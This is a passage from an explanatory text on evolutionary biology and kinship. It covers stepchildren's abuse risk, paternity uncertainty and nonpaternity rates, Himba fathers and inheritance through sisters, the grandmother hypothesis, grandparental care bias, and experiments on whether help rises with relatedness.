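Poverty does not seem to explain much of stepchildren's extra risk. In one Canadian study, Daly and Wilson found that stepfamilies were about as common in rich districts as in poor ones, and that mothers' ages accounted for only 13% of the extra abuse. Fathers' ages made a larger difference in the British homicides. Nobes, Panagiotaki and colleagues concluded from Colombian data on physical abuse that factors such as the father's age, not lack of relatedness, explained stepfathers' higher rates of violence (*Child Abuse By Stepparents*, 2018).

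Three North American studies included 42 homes where an abuser lived with both stepchildren and children of his or her own. In 38 of them, only the stepchildren were abused. This is the best evidence that stepchildren's greater risk isn't explained by stepfathers simply being more violent men. An indiscriminately violent man would have abused his own children too, especially since stepchildren are nearly always the eldest and the youngest children are usually abused slightly more. However, the abusers had probably known their own children since birth, and often had not known their stepchildren as babies, so these homes can't show whether genetic relatedness or knowing a child from birth made the difference.

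Nobes and colleagues propose that a child is in most danger during its first year with a father or stepfather, before the man has bonded with it. For genetic fathers, that is the child's first year of life, when 111 of their 176 victims under five died. A stepfather can arrive later, so the most dangerous year can come later too. This would explain the peak among one-year-olds, but the British records do not include how long each man had known the child.

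The theory could also explain why the excess shrinks as children grow up. Relatedness alone cannot easily explain this, because it does not change with age. Daly and Wilson had found a similar decline in Canadian abuse cases. Children with a stepparent were 40 times as likely as other children to suffer serious abuse when they were under five, but about ten times as likely at 11 to 17. They suggested that stepparents resent small children most because small children need the most care, and because partners and relatives press stepparents hardest to act like real parents when the children are small.

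Evidence from everyday life is mixed. In a British study by Elsa Ferri, children got on worse with stepparents than with genetic parents, even when the stepparent had arrived when they were babies. In the village Flinn studied, stepfathers who had moved in while the mother was pregnant were more hostile to the children than stepfathers who came later. This is hard to reconcile with Holland's theory that early care creates the bond. But according to PsyPost, Pettay and colleagues found that stepfathers' bonds with their stepchildren depended on how early they began living together and for how long. Men who like a child may also stay longer, so a long stay may not have caused the bond.

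A better test would follow men who moved in with a woman pregnant by another man and later had a child with her. Each man would have known both children from birth, in the same home and with the same mother, so neither poverty nor a violent temper could explain why he treated them differently. Researchers would still have to allow for birth order and for the man's age when each child was small. They would also be testing the effect of his beliefs about paternity, because he would know which child was his.

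## Do men invest less when fatherhood is in doubt?

A stepfather usually knows a child is not his, but other men may only suspect it. A woman who gives birth can be sure the baby is hers, while the man has to judge from clues, such as whether she seems faithful and whether the child looks like him. If the probability that he is the father is *p*, his expected relatedness to the child is *p* × 0.5. At 98% this is 0.49, almost the same as the mother's 0.5. At 50% it is only 0.25, the same as his relatedness to a full sister's child.

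Selection could therefore have favoured men who gave less to children they had reason to doubt were theirs. The strength of that pressure depends on how often men unknowingly raised other men's children and how accurate their suspicions were.

### How often the presumed father is not the genetic father

The nonpaternity rate is the share of children whose presumed father is not their genetic father. Researchers often put it at 10% or more, usually without evidence. *How Well Does Paternity Confidence Match Actual Paternity?* (Anderson 2006) compared 67 studies, grouped by how confident the men were likely to be that they were the genetic fathers. Among confident men, the rate was typically 1.7%, or 3.3% including studies with unclear methods, according to the blog post *The paternity myth*. Among men who had disputed paternity and gone to a testing laboratory, the median was about 30%.

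Neither figure is the rate for a whole population, because men with doubts may refuse to join a genetic study and few men ever get a laboratory test. But the gap between them shows that men's confidence is related to whether they are the father. It is far from reliable, since about 70% of the men who doubted enough to get a test were the father. Men who felt sure that a child was not theirs were also no less likely to be the father than men who merely wanted to find out.

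Modern rates could understate past ones, because contraception prevents many of the children that affairs would once have produced. Geneticists can estimate past rates using the Y chromosome, which sons inherit from their fathers almost unchanged. If a family tree traces two living men back to the same seventeenth-century farmer through fathers and sons only, their Y chromosomes should match. If they don't, another man fathered a child somewhere along the two lines. Dividing the number of such cases by the number of births in the lines gives a rate per generation.

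Larmuseau, Matthijs and Wenseleers (2016) reviewed historical estimates of how often the presumed father was not the biological father in several populations, and found low rates there too. The New York Times (2016) reported that the rate is usually about 1% across methods and cultures. But it varies with circumstances. In the Low Countries over the past five centuries, estimates for married couples ranged from 0.4% to 5.9%, and were highest among poor families in the crowded cities of the late nineteenth century.

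Some African samples have higher rates. *Elevated germline mutation rate in teenage fathers* gives 8.2% for African families who had paid for DNA tests so that relatives could join them in Germany. These families presumably expected the tests to confirm the relationship. In *Ancestral Stories of Ghanaian Bimoba Reflect Millennia-Old Genetic Lineages*, 8 of 116 father-son pairs (6.9%) did not match. But one of the 27 mothers tested did not match her son either, so a few of the father-son mismatches may be due to adoptions or mixed-up samples.

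The highest reliably measured rate comes from the Himba, who herd livestock in north-west Namibia. In 2020 the anthropologist Brooke Scelza and colleagues reported that husbands were not the genetic fathers of 48% of their wives' children. Himba families arrange marriages, husbands spend long periods away with the herds, and both spouses commonly have lovers without much stigma. A child from an affair is called *omoka*, but the mother's husband is still its social father. He may even be the social father of children he could not have conceived. *The ethics and logistics of field-based genetic paternity studies* (Scelza, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020) describes girls who marry in childhood and never live with their husbands. If such a woman has children before she remarries, her first husband has obligations to them.

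Himba parents correctly judged whether the husband was the father of 73% of the children, according to UNSW's *The deep evolutionary links between monogamy and fatherhood are more complicated than thought* (2020). Most of their mistakes were attributing a lover's child to the husband. If all the mistakes were of that kind, husbands would claim 79 of every 100 children and would have fathered 52 of those 79. A man's expected relatedness would be about 0.33 to a child he claimed and zero to a child he attributed to a lover (*omoka*). A man who gave care in line with relatedness would treat the two very differently.

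### Doubt, anger and divorce

The best-known American evidence again comes from interviews with men in Albuquerque. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (2006), in *Demographic Correlates of Paternity Confidence and Pregnancy Outcomes Among Albuquerque Men*, used the men's reports on 3,360 pregnancies. The men had low confidence that they were the father in only 49 of these pregnancies, and declined to answer for roughly another 3%.

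In *Confidence of paternity, divorce, and investment in children by Albuquerque men* (2007), the same researchers looked at what the men did afterwards. Men who doubted that a child was theirs were more likely to divorce its mother. Even after allowing for divorce, they spent less time with the child in groups with other people and were less likely to be closely involved in its schooling, but they spent as much time alone with the child as other fathers did.

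A man who thinks his wife has slept with someone else has reason to doubt that the child is his, but he also has a grievance against her. Either could make him leave, and a man who leaves tends to do less for all her children, including those he is sure are his. Controlling for divorce removes the effect of moving out but not the effect of his anger. A husband who is barely speaking to his wife may skip family outings and parents' evenings whoever the father is, and these resemble the two kinds of involvement that fell.

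Doubt was also more common when the couple were unmarried or had not planned the pregnancy, so some of these men may never have wanted to be fathers. *The role of parental religiosity in shaping paternal investment* notes that unmarried American fathers invest less than married ones even in their biological children. But if the men who stay despite their doubts are the ones who have grown fond of the child, comparing only men who stayed will make doubt look less important than it is.

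Comparing two children of the same couple, when the husband doubts he is the father of only one, would help separate the effect of doubt from that of anger at his wife, which should affect how he treats both. Biologists can go further with birds by experimentally lowering a male's paternity. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster summarize that work as showing that males of many species give less care in response, but that the effect is weaker and less universal than theorists first predicted.

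### Himba fathers

Among the Himba, researchers can study doubt about fatherhood almost separately from anger, because a husband who thinks a child is not his has much less reason to feel betrayed. Prall and Scelza (2020), in *Why men invest in non-biological offspring*, compared children whom families regarded as the husband's own with those they regarded as *omoka*, or fathered by another man. They classified each child by the husband's belief where they had it, and otherwise by what the mother or the grown child said.

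| Measure | *Omoka* sons compared with other sons | *Omoka* daughters compared with other daughters |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts of livestock from the father | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Payment to the bride's family when a son marries | no clear difference | does not apply |
| Weight for age | no clear difference | lower |
| Sent to live with another family | more often | no clear difference |

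In a statistical model that allowed for some fathers being more generous than others, the probability that *omoka* children received less livestock ranged from 49% to 67%, where 50% would mean no sign of a difference. The probability was about 97% that *omoka* girls weighed less than other girls, and 99.9% that *omoka* boys were more likely than other boys to live with a foster family. The effect on weight was small, and knowing which children were *omoka* hardly improved predictions of children's size.

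Prall and Scelza think visibility explains the pattern, because everyone sees a transfer of cattle but few people see who gets the meat at supper. They told 16 Himba men about imaginary fathers who favoured their genetic children. The men largely agreed that such favouritism was wrong. They also said it was fairly common, and that a father could be scolded for it, lose his good name or even lose the less-favoured child to its mother's relatives. In one case, a man refused to pay for a son's marriage, and the man's brother offered to pay on condition that the boy would be his from then on. Men also told the researchers that women like a generous man, other men listen to him, and people choose their chief for his generosity.

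A father who treats all the children alike may gain allies and lovers, which would fit the view that motives track fitness. He may also just love the children he has brought up. We would expect equal gifts in either case, but they are harder to reconcile with a simple evolved rule that a man gives less to any child he thinks another man fathered.

The two differences in the table are some evidence for such a rule, but both have other possible causes. The *omoka* girls may be lighter because they work harder, rather than because they get less food. Prall and Scelza suggest that they may do so to make up for their position, and one man described a father who had turned against a girl but warmed to her again because she was so hard-working. Daughters' work and marriage payments give a father reason to keep them at home, whereas young sons contribute less. That would explain why fathers send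 away *omoka* sons and not *omoka* daughters, but not why they send away *omoka* sons more than their other sons, so doubt about paternity probably does affect how they treat sons.

Equal treatment also costs these men fairly little. A son's marriage typically costs one or two cattle and one or two smaller animals. When a man dies, most of his herd goes to other heirs, usually his sisters' sons.

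### Why a man might leave his property to his sister's children

In a number of societies, men leave property or titles to their sisters' sons. If a man were certain that his children were his own, Hamilton's rule would seem to favor leaving them to his own son, because his relatedness is 0.5 to his son and 0.25 to his sister's. In 1974 Alexander proposed that doubt about paternity could explain the practice. Even if a man is unsure who anyone's father is, he can be sure that he and his sister have the same mother and that his sister's children are hers.

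If a husband has probability *p* of being the father of his wife's child, his expected relatedness to that child is *p*/2. He and his sister have a relatedness of 0.25 through their mother, plus another 0.25 if they have the same father. Suppose that each child the husband did not father was fathered by a different, unrelated man. The man and his sister then share a father only if their mother's husband fathered both of them, which has probability *p*². His expected relatedness to his sister is therefore (1 + *p*²)/4, and his expected relatedness to her child is half that, (1 + *p*²)/8.

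If husbands father a share *p* of their wives' children, a man is equally related to his wife's child and his sister's child when *p*/2 = (1 + *p*²)/8, which rearranges to *p*² − 4*p* + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is *p* = 2 − √3, or about 0.27. Doubt about fatherhood alone would therefore favour investing in the sister's child only where husbands fathered fewer than about 27% of their wives' children. Himba husbands father about 52%, so their average relatedness is 0.26 to a wife's child and 0.16 to a sister's.

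Rogers (2013), in *Genetic relatedness to sisters' children has been underestimated*, objected to the assumption that each child a woman has outside her marriage has a different father. If she has several children by the same lover, those children are more closely related to one another, so a man is more closely related to his sister's children. The table applies Rogers's method to the Himba. A Himba man's relatedness to his wife's child is 0.26 in every row.

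| Who fathers the children that husbands do not | Doubt favours the sister's child if *p* is below | Himba man's relatedness to his sister's child |
|---|---|---|
| A different man each time | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| One lover for each woman | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Each woman has all her children by one man, whether her husband or a lover | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even in the last row, the wife's child is slightly more closely related to the man than his sister's child is, and that row cannot describe the Himba. If it did, about half of couples would have children by a lover, but 70% had at least one, so many must have had children by both the husband and a lover. Relatedness alone does not support the UNSW article's claim that leaving cattle to a sister's sons "makes solid Darwinian sense" for Himba men because of their doubtful paternity.

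But relatedness is only one part of Hamilton's rule. On the first row's figures, a man would still do more for his inclusive fitness by leaving the herd to a sister's child if that child gained more than 1.6 times as much as a wife's child would. Rogers adds that each further gift to the same child may do less good, as with Dawkins's cake. That could justify leaving his sister's children a share of the herd, though not most of it.

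### Other explanations for inheritance through sisters

Clare Holden, Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace proposed in 2003 that inheritance through women is a way for parents to favour daughters. A woman's relatedness to her daughter's child is 0.25, but her relatedness to her son's wife's child is only 0.25 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that her son is the father. She should therefore give property to a son only if it would bring him more than 1/*p* times as many extra children as it would bring a daughter. The benefit to a son would have to be about 2% larger if *p* were 0.98, and about 92% larger at the Himba's *p* of 0.52.

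Cattle often meet this condition because they help a man marry several wives, whereas a garden may feed a daughter's children as well as a son's. This fits the finding that inheritance through women is more common where people lack valuable property that someone can control. The Himba are harder to explain because they have cattle, and according to *Resource demands reduce partner discrimination in Himba women*, only men inherit large herds. Passing a herd from a man to his sister's son keeps it in male hands while every genetic link runs through a woman. That arrangement would suit the man's mother, but this doesn't explain why he accepts it.

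John Hartung extended the comparison over several generations. Each time property passes from father to son, there is another chance that the heir is not a genetic relative, so the risk grows with each generation. When inheritance runs from father to son, a Himba man's second heir is his son's son, with an expected relatedness of 0.07. When it runs through sisters, the second heir is his sister's daughter's son, with a relatedness of 0.08. But the first heir counts too, and a son's expected relatedness is much higher than that of the first heir through sisters. If a herd helped every future heir equally, the relatedness of all of them would add up to 0.35 through sons and 0.32 through sisters. If each woman had only one lover, the total through sisters would rise to 0.38, higher than the total through sons. So Hartung's argument could just about work for the Himba, if herds survive for many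 generations and siblings often share a father.

Laura Fortunato's explanation depends on men having several wives. If everyone leaves property to sisters' children, a man's own children inherit from their mother's brothers. If he has three wives, the brothers of all three may provide for his children, which can make up for what he gives to his sisters' children. In Fortunato's model, this can happen even when *p* is well above 0.27.

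Among the Mosuo, farmers in south-west China, living arrangements may affect men's investment more than doubt about fatherhood does. Traditionally, brothers and sisters stay in their mother's house all their lives, and a husband visits his wife at night and goes home in the morning. The women of a house raise their children together and share the food. *Communal breeding promotes a matrilineal social system where husband and wife live apart* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2013) argues that a man who works on his wife's farm therefore also feeds her sisters' children, who are not related to him.

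If two sisters in each house have one child each, the average relatedness of a man to the children he feeds on his wife's farm is *p*/4, where *p* is the probability of paternity, because only one of them might be his. On his own sisters' farm it is (1 + *p*²)/8. Both averages are 0.25 if paternity is certain, but any doubt makes the average higher on his sisters' farm. With three mothers in each house, the average on his wife's farm falls to 0.17 even if he is certain of his paternity. Greater doubt then has little effect on which farm he should choose. In the model, it mainly makes men do less farm work for anyone and spend the time attracting other women.

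In *Communal breeding by women is associated with lower investment from husbands* (2022), He, Rui and colleagues tested this by recording who was working in which fields at planting and harvest. For each additional woman with children under 15 in a wife's household, the odds that her husband helped there were 41% lower. In the men's own family homes, the estimated reduction for each additional mother was 21%, which was not statistically significant, but a reduction as large as 41% was also consistent with the data. Perhaps a household with more women simply needs fewer men in the fields.

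Across societies, inheritance through women tends to go with low paternity confidence, but the inheritance rule may cause the low confidence rather than result from it. Men have a strong reason to control whom their wives sleep with when their sons inherit from them, and less reason when their heirs are their sisters' children.

These customs can also change within a lifetime or two. *A rapid decline in gender bias relates to changes in subsistence practices* covers more than 70 years in 17 Tibetan villages, where inheritance went from favouring daughters to treating both sexes more equally as livelihoods changed. In a recent survey, most Himba men said they would rather leave their cattle through the male line. At current rates, this would raise their expected relatedness to their heirs from about 0.16 to 0.26, and the herd would go to the boys they had brought up.

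## Why grandmothers help, and why the mother's side helps more

If a man is unsure whether he is a child's father, his parents can't be sure that the child is their grandchild. The mother's mother has no such doubt. If uncertainty about fatherhood makes people care less for children, the father's parents should do less for the child than the mother's mother does.

It is also puzzling that so many children have a living grandmother, since most animals breed until they die. In the Finnish parishes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, women had their last child at 39 on average, and those who reached 50 lived to about 68.

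### The grandmother hypothesis

According to the grandmother hypothesis, women evolved to live long past childbearing because the help they gave their children and grandchildren increased the number of their descendants. Some researchers use the same name for a bolder claim, that women evolved to stop having children so that they could help with grandchildren. *A Theory for the Origin of Human Menopause* lists definitions of both kinds.

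The bolder claim requires far more help from grandmothers. A woman is half as closely related to a grandchild as to a child, so her help must produce more than two extra grandchildren for each child she gives up having. If her fertility would have ended anyway, even one extra grandchild is a gain.

The hypothesis owes much to fieldwork by Kristen Hawkes, James O'Connell and Nicholas Blurton Jones among the Hadza. Hadza women dig up starchy tubers, a reliable food that small children are not strong enough to dig up themselves. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023) recounts that a mother's foraging usually supported her weaned children, but when she had a newborn, their grandmother supported them instead. With that help, a woman could have her next baby sooner. Without contraception, human births are about three years apart, compared with four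 or five years for chimpanzees. Grandmothers who aged a little more slowly could help for longer, so slower ageing would spread.

The first Hadza sample was small, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (2020) calls the reported output of Hadza grandmothers implausibly high. Among the Ache and the Hiwi of South America, grandmothers produce little surplus food compared with men.

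### Grandmothers in parish records

Foraging studies measure food rather than descendants. Lahdenperä, Lummaa, Helle and colleagues (2004) counted descendants in *Fitness benefits of prolonged post-reproductive lifespan in women*, using records of 537 Finnish women and more than 2,300 Canadian women who lived before modern medicine and birth control. In both countries, a woman had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years she lived past 50.

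In Hamilton's terms, two grandchildren count as much as one child. A woman who stayed fertile for those ten years might have had three more children at the usual spacing. Her fertility would probably have been falling, and a late baby might have lost its mother young, but the equivalent of one child is still small compared with three. Lahdenperä and colleagues therefore treat grandmothers' help as enough to explain why women live so long after menopause, but not why menopause evolved.

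Children with a living grandmother were more likely to survive between the ages of two and 15, but not before two, when they were mostly breastfed. This age pattern is the study's best evidence against the possibility that healthy or prosperous families simply had both long-lived grandmothers and many grandchildren, since good family health should have protected babies as well. The study also controlled for social status and compared brothers and sisters within families.

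In *Using Geographic Distance as a Potential Proxy for Help*, Engelhardt, Bergeron and colleagues (2019) studied French settlers in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Quebec, taking account of how far grandmothers lived from their daughters. Women whose mothers were alive had 2.1 more children, and 1.1 more who reached 15, than women whose mothers were dead. Some comparisons were between a woman who started her family before her mother died and a sister who started hers afterwards. According to Science News Explores' *Grandmother can be good for grandkids*, daughters had 0.5 fewer children for every 100 kilometres between them and their mothers, and the benefit disappeared beyond 350 kilometres. Distance is not a perfect measure of help, because women who settled far away may have had harder lives for other reasons.

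### Which relatives keep children alive

Sear and Mace (2008), in *Who keeps children alive?*, reviewed 45 populations, most with little or no modern medicine. A mother's death raised her children's risk of dying in all 28 populations where researchers had studied the effect. Other relatives mattered less consistently.

| Living relative | Populations | Children survived better | No clear effect | Children survived worse |
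|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's mother | 13 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Father's mother | 17 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Mother's father | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Father's father | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Father | 22 | 7 | 15 | 0 |

The table counts studies, and a small study will often miss a real effect. The difference between nine of 13 studies for the mother's mother and nine of 17 for the father's mother could easily be due to chance. If healthy families explained the whole pattern, a living grandfather should have been as good a sign for a child as a living grandmother, but he was not.

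The two grandmothers may help in different ways. In several populations the mother's mother mattered most around weaning, when children are first exposed to infections in food and often have to compete with a new baby. The father's mother tended to matter most in the first month or year, whether she helped or harmed. Sear and Mace suggest that she affects the baby through its mother, by sparing the mother work during pregnancy or by making her life miserable. A time-use study in Ethiopia found that mothers' mothers took on heavy housework, while fathers' mothers were more likely to help in the fields and so might get a share of the harvest.

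A grandmother's help also has limits. Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to Fitness Benefits of Prolonged Post-reproductive Lifespan in Women*, followed 5,815 Finnish children. Having a mother's mother aged 50 to 75 raised a child's odds of surviving from two to five by about 30%. But babies whose father's mother was over 75 had 37% lower odds of surviving to two than babies whose father's mother was dead. The eldest son usually inherited the farm, so a grandmother living in the house was likely to be the father's mother, and a frail old woman and a baby might compete for food and attention. Infection is an unlikely explanation, since only seven grandchildren died of the same cause as a grandmother around the time of her death.

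However, the contrast between old mothers' mothers and old fathers' mothers is weaker than it looks. The estimate for mothers' mothers over 75 was 31% lower odds, which was not statistically significant but is close to the 37% for fathers' mothers. The harm may come from having any very old grandmother, whether or not she lives with the family.

Grandmothers also matter less where fewer children die. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* (Chapman and Lummaa, 2024) found that grandmothers' effect on child survival shrank as Finnish death rates fell, even though they had more opportunity to help.

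### Why fertility ends

If grandmothers' help cannot make up for the loss of fertility, something else must explain menopause. Fertility declines at similar ages in women and female chimpanzees, so menopause may simply be the result of humans evolving to live longer without staying fertile for longer.

Another account is that late births endanger the children a woman already has. Few babies survived if their mothers died in childbirth. In nineteenth-century Sweden, only 1.6% did. But older children were much safer. Five of the studies Sear and Mace reviewed found that a mother's death made no difference to a child's survival once the child was two, presumably because other people took over the child's care. So a woman of 45 whose youngest child is six would put fewer lives at risk by having another baby than this account requires.

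Michael Cant and Rufus Johnstone proposed that menopause reduces competition between women in the same household. Suppose a bride moves in with her husband's family and there is not enough food for both her and her mother-in-law to raise babies. The older woman is related to the bride's children through her son, but the bride is not related to her mother-in-law's children, so the older woman has more reason to stop having babies. Among some whales that also outlive their fertility, a female becomes more closely related to her group as she ages.

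Even the modest claim that grandmothers' help made long lives evolve has critics. Kachel and colleagues ran three simulations and found that this help was too weak to do so. Fox, Johow and Knapp (2011), in *The Selfish Grandma Gene*, objected that the simulations included only daughters' children, and so left out the help a grandmother could give her sons' children. The claim also has trouble explaining why men live almost as long as women, since in Finland a living grandfather did not increase his children's reproductive success. Men's long lives might be a side effect of selection on women, or might have evolved because some old men still father children.

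### Which grandparents care most

In 1996 Harald Euler and Barbara Weitzel asked adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how much each grandparent had cared for them in childhood. The mother's mother was rated highest, followed by the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. Researchers have since found similar results in many countries. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* (2014) describes this order as perhaps the most robust pattern in the field. *Do mothers also “manipulate” grandparental care?* (2018) places the mother's father and the father's mother about level, but also places the mother's mother first and the father's father last.

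Adults remember imperfectly who looked after them at three, and their memories may reflect which side of the family their mother talked about fondly. A grandfather can also be affectionate without doing much to keep a small child alive. The mother's father ranks second in the ratings of care, but he improved survival in only two of 12 populations.

### How much doubt about fatherhood could explain

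Euler and Weitzel explained the order by uncertainty about paternity. A mother's mother is certain that the child is her grandchild. A mother's father might not be his daughter's biological father, and a father's mother can't be sure that her son fathered the child, so each has certainty *p*, where *p* is, as before, the probability of paternity. A father's father faces both doubts, so his certainty is *p*². Multiplying each certainty by 0.25 gives that grandparent's expected relatedness to the child.

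| Grandparent | Certainty | *p* = 0.98 | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.52 (Himba) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's mother | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mother's father | *p* | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.130 |
| Father's mother | *p* | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.130 |
| Father's father | *p*² | 0.240 | 0.203 | 0.068 |

At the usual nonpaternity rate of 1% to 2%, the father's father is at most 4% less related to the child than the mother's mother is. If he does a fifth less for the child and help is proportional to relatedness, *p*² must be 0.8, so the nonpaternity rate must be about 11%. Researchers who made this calculation from people's ratings of their grandparents got rates of 10% to 20%, several times higher than genetic tests find.

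Help need not be proportional to relatedness, though. As with Dawkins's cake, a grandmother whose time would help her son's and daughter's children equally should spend all of it with her daughter's. But at *p* = 0.98, her time has to help her son's baby only about 2% more to outweigh the difference in relatedness, and children's needs usually differ by far more than that.

The preference might instead have evolved when paternity was less certain and persisted since, as the taste for sugar has. At the Himba's rate of extra-pair paternity, a grandmother would have good reason to prefer her daughters' children. Nobody knows the rates of 50,000 years ago. Fox and colleagues argue that they were probably about as low as today's, at 1.3% to 3.7%, but their genetic evidence goes back only a few thousand years. An explanation that relies on an unknown past rate is hard to refute, but if the preference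 is fixed and inherited, it should be about as strong where paternity is nearly certain as where it is not.

Uncertain paternity alone also gives no reason for the mother's father to do more than the father's mother, so Chrastil and colleagues (2006) predict equal care from them. In 2005, Simon Laham and colleagues added that grandparents put their effort into the grandchildren they can be surest are theirs. If a father's mother also has a daughter with children, she can be surer of those grandchildren than of her son's children. A mother's father has no surer grandchildren than his daughters' children, because both links to a son's children are in doubt. Laham's group found that people felt closer to their mother's father than to their father's mother only if the father's mother also had grandchildren through a daughter. This supports the idea that grandchildren compete for her time. It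 is weaker evidence that paternity is the reason, because a woman might put her daughter's family first simply because she is closer to her daughter.

### Mothers, daughters and daughters-in-law

Many sociologists start from that closeness. Women do most of the work of keeping relatives in touch, and parents decide who sees their children. A new mother who wants help is likely to ask her own mother, so the baby also gets to know the mother's father. Without any further assumption, this implies that the mother's father should help more than the father's mother, and the gap could be large even if everyone were certain of paternity. Families in which the father is raising the children alone would be a good test, because he would decide which grandparents to ask for help, while any doubt about his paternity would be unchanged.

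The closeness of mothers and daughters may have evolved for reasons unrelated to doubt about fatherhood. A woman's mother is related to all of the woman's children, while her mother-in-law is related only to those fathered by her own son, who can marry again if his wife dies or is worn out. So even if fatherhood were certain, the mother's mother would have more to gain from keeping the young woman healthy. *Matrilateral bias of grandparental investment in grandchildren* (2022) lists a related idea, that the father's relatives gain more from additional grandchildren and the mother's from better care of those already born. It reports no consensus on how much each explanation contributes.

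Grandmothers' age may contribute too. Women usually have children younger than men do, so a child's maternal grandmother tends to be younger than the paternal one. In Finland, maternal grandmothers were 66 on average when their last grandchild was born, and paternal grandmothers were 69. Several survival studies allowed for age and still found differences between maternal and paternal grandmothers, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

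### The X chromosome

Fox, Sear and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Grandma plays favourites* that grandmothers' effects depend on the X chromosome. A woman has two X chromosomes and a man has one, which he gets from his mother and passes whole to each daughter but never to a son. A gene on one of a woman's X chromosomes so has a 50% chance of reaching her son's daughter and no chance of reaching her son's son. It has a 25% chance of reaching each of her daughter's children, whatever their sex. The X carries only a small part of all genes, so overall relatedness varies much less. It is about 0.27 between a father's mother and her granddaughter, about 0.23 between a father's mother and her grandson, and 0.25 between a mother's mother and a grandchild of either sex.

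Boys survived less well with a living father's mother in all seven populations that Fox's group compared, and girls survived better in six. However, only five of the 28 separate effects were statistically significant. Chapman, Pettay and colleagues (2018) tested the idea directly on 4,494 grandchildren in *Limited support for the X-linked grandmother hypothesis in pre-industrial Finland*. The key prediction is that girls do better with a father's mother than with a mother's mother, and they did not. Girls did survive better than boys when only the father's mother was alive, but this is weak support because girls in these parishes survived slightly better than boys anyway.

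Doubt about paternity is not a serious objection to this hypothesis. Even if 20% of children had a different father, the chance that a son's daughter inherits a given gene on her grandmother's X would fall only from 50% to 40%. A bigger problem is that the hypothesis does not explain why the mother's side helps more. Averaged over grandsons and granddaughters, a father's mother has an X-relatedness of 0.25, the same as a mother's mother. A gene on a man's X has a 50% chance of reaching his daughter's child, so if the X governed grandparents' care, the mother's father should help most.

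Evidence on whether grandparents prefer girls is mixed. Euler and Weitzel's participants rated the care granddaughters had received at 4.45 on average, and the care grandsons had received at 4.23. Tanskanen and colleagues (2011), in *Do grandparents favor granddaughters?*, describe earlier findings in modern societies as weak and inconsistent, with several studies finding no preference.

### Where wives join their husbands' families

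If help depended on living nearby, the father's side should help more wherever couples live with the husband's relatives, and in some places it does. Alexander Pashos reported in 2000 that people from rural Greece, where couples traditionally lived near the husband's family, remembered more care from their father's parents. Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, who trace descent through men, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder found no benefit from having a living maternal grandmother, and thought this was because of the male line's importance.

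But Finnish wives also commonly joined their husbands' families, and there it was the mother's mother who improved survival. Mandinka wives in rural Gambia also join their husbands' families, in compounds shared by men of one male line. *Grandmothers and Children's Schooling in Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that a mother's mother there seemed to double a child's chance of survival, while a father's mother had no effect. These grandmothers helped from outside the household, which suggests that a woman's tie to her daughter can matter more than living with the child.

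Living among the mother's relatives does not guarantee their help either. In a farming community where women usually live near their mothers and sisters, *Kin and Child Survival in Rural Malawi* (2008) found higher child mortality when the maternal grandmother was present. Daughters fared worse than sons, and children fared worse where women owned the land. The study suggests that this is because relatives compete for the same resources when a grandmother has several daughters with families nearby.

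## Does help rise with relatedness? Emergencies, organ donation and wills

Parents, stepparents and grandparents each have a special role in a child's life, so differences in their care may come from the role rather than relatedness. Hamilton's rule predicts more generally that, if costs and benefits are equal, people will do more for a sibling than for a nephew, and more for a nephew than for a cousin. Researchers have looked for this pattern in imaginary rescues, painful exercises, gifts of money and wills.

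### Imaginary rescues

Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, asked people whom they would help in life-or-death situations and with everyday favours. The participants were students in the United States and Japan, according to University of Minnesota Libraries' *Understanding Altruism*. The life-or-death situations included saving someone from a burning house at some risk, and the everyday favours included helping someone find a lost item and being late for a meeting as a result.

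| Choice | Life or death | Everyday favour |
|---|---|---|
| Close or distant relative | close relative | kinship mattered less |
| Age | young over old | very young or very old over those in between |
| Health | healthy over sick | sick over healthy |
| Wealth | wealthy over poor | poor over wealthy |

In everyday life the students helped whoever needed it most. When lives were at stake, they favoured people with more reproductive value, including women who had not reached menopause over women who had. But someone who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would also choose the young and healthy. To distinguish this motive from a preference for reproductive value, researchers would need to check whether the preference drops more sharply around the age of 50 for women than for men. Good manners less easily explain the preference for wealthy people, though a rich relative may also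 be better able to return the favour.

Burnstein and colleagues expected kinship to matter more when the stakes were higher. Hamilton's rule does not imply this by itself, because doubling both *B* and *C* does not change whether *rB* exceeds *C*. Kinship should matter more in rescues if rescues do less good relative to their cost than favours do. The rule supports a favour worth ten times its cost even for a cousin, but a rescue worth only three times its cost only for a parent, child or full sibling. Kinship should also matter more when help cannot be repaid, and a friend who could return a lift to the shops cannot repay someone who died saving them.

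Later surveys found a similar pattern. Hames describes one by Steve Stewart-Williams, in which students generally helped their friends at least as much as their relatives, but strongly favoured relatives as helping required greater sacrifice, even though they felt closer to their friends and partners. All of these findings come from answers to questions rather than from observed behaviour in emergencies.

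### Pain in exchange for money

*Kinship and altruism* (Madsen, Tunney and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which helping a relative meant enduring real pain. Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair and held the position for as long as they could. It becomes much more painful after about 100 seconds. The longer they lasted, the more money the researchers paid to a person named in advance. On different days this was the participant, a parent or sibling, a relative with an *r* of 0.25 such as an aunt or nephew, or a cousin.

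In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for every 20 seconds. In the second, 40 London students earned 70p, and the possible recipients also included a best friend and a children's charity. In both, participants on average held on longer for closer relatives. Individual participants' trends averaged about 0.9 standard deviations above zero. If those trends follow a bell curve, roughly four in five participants tended to hold on longer for closer relatives.

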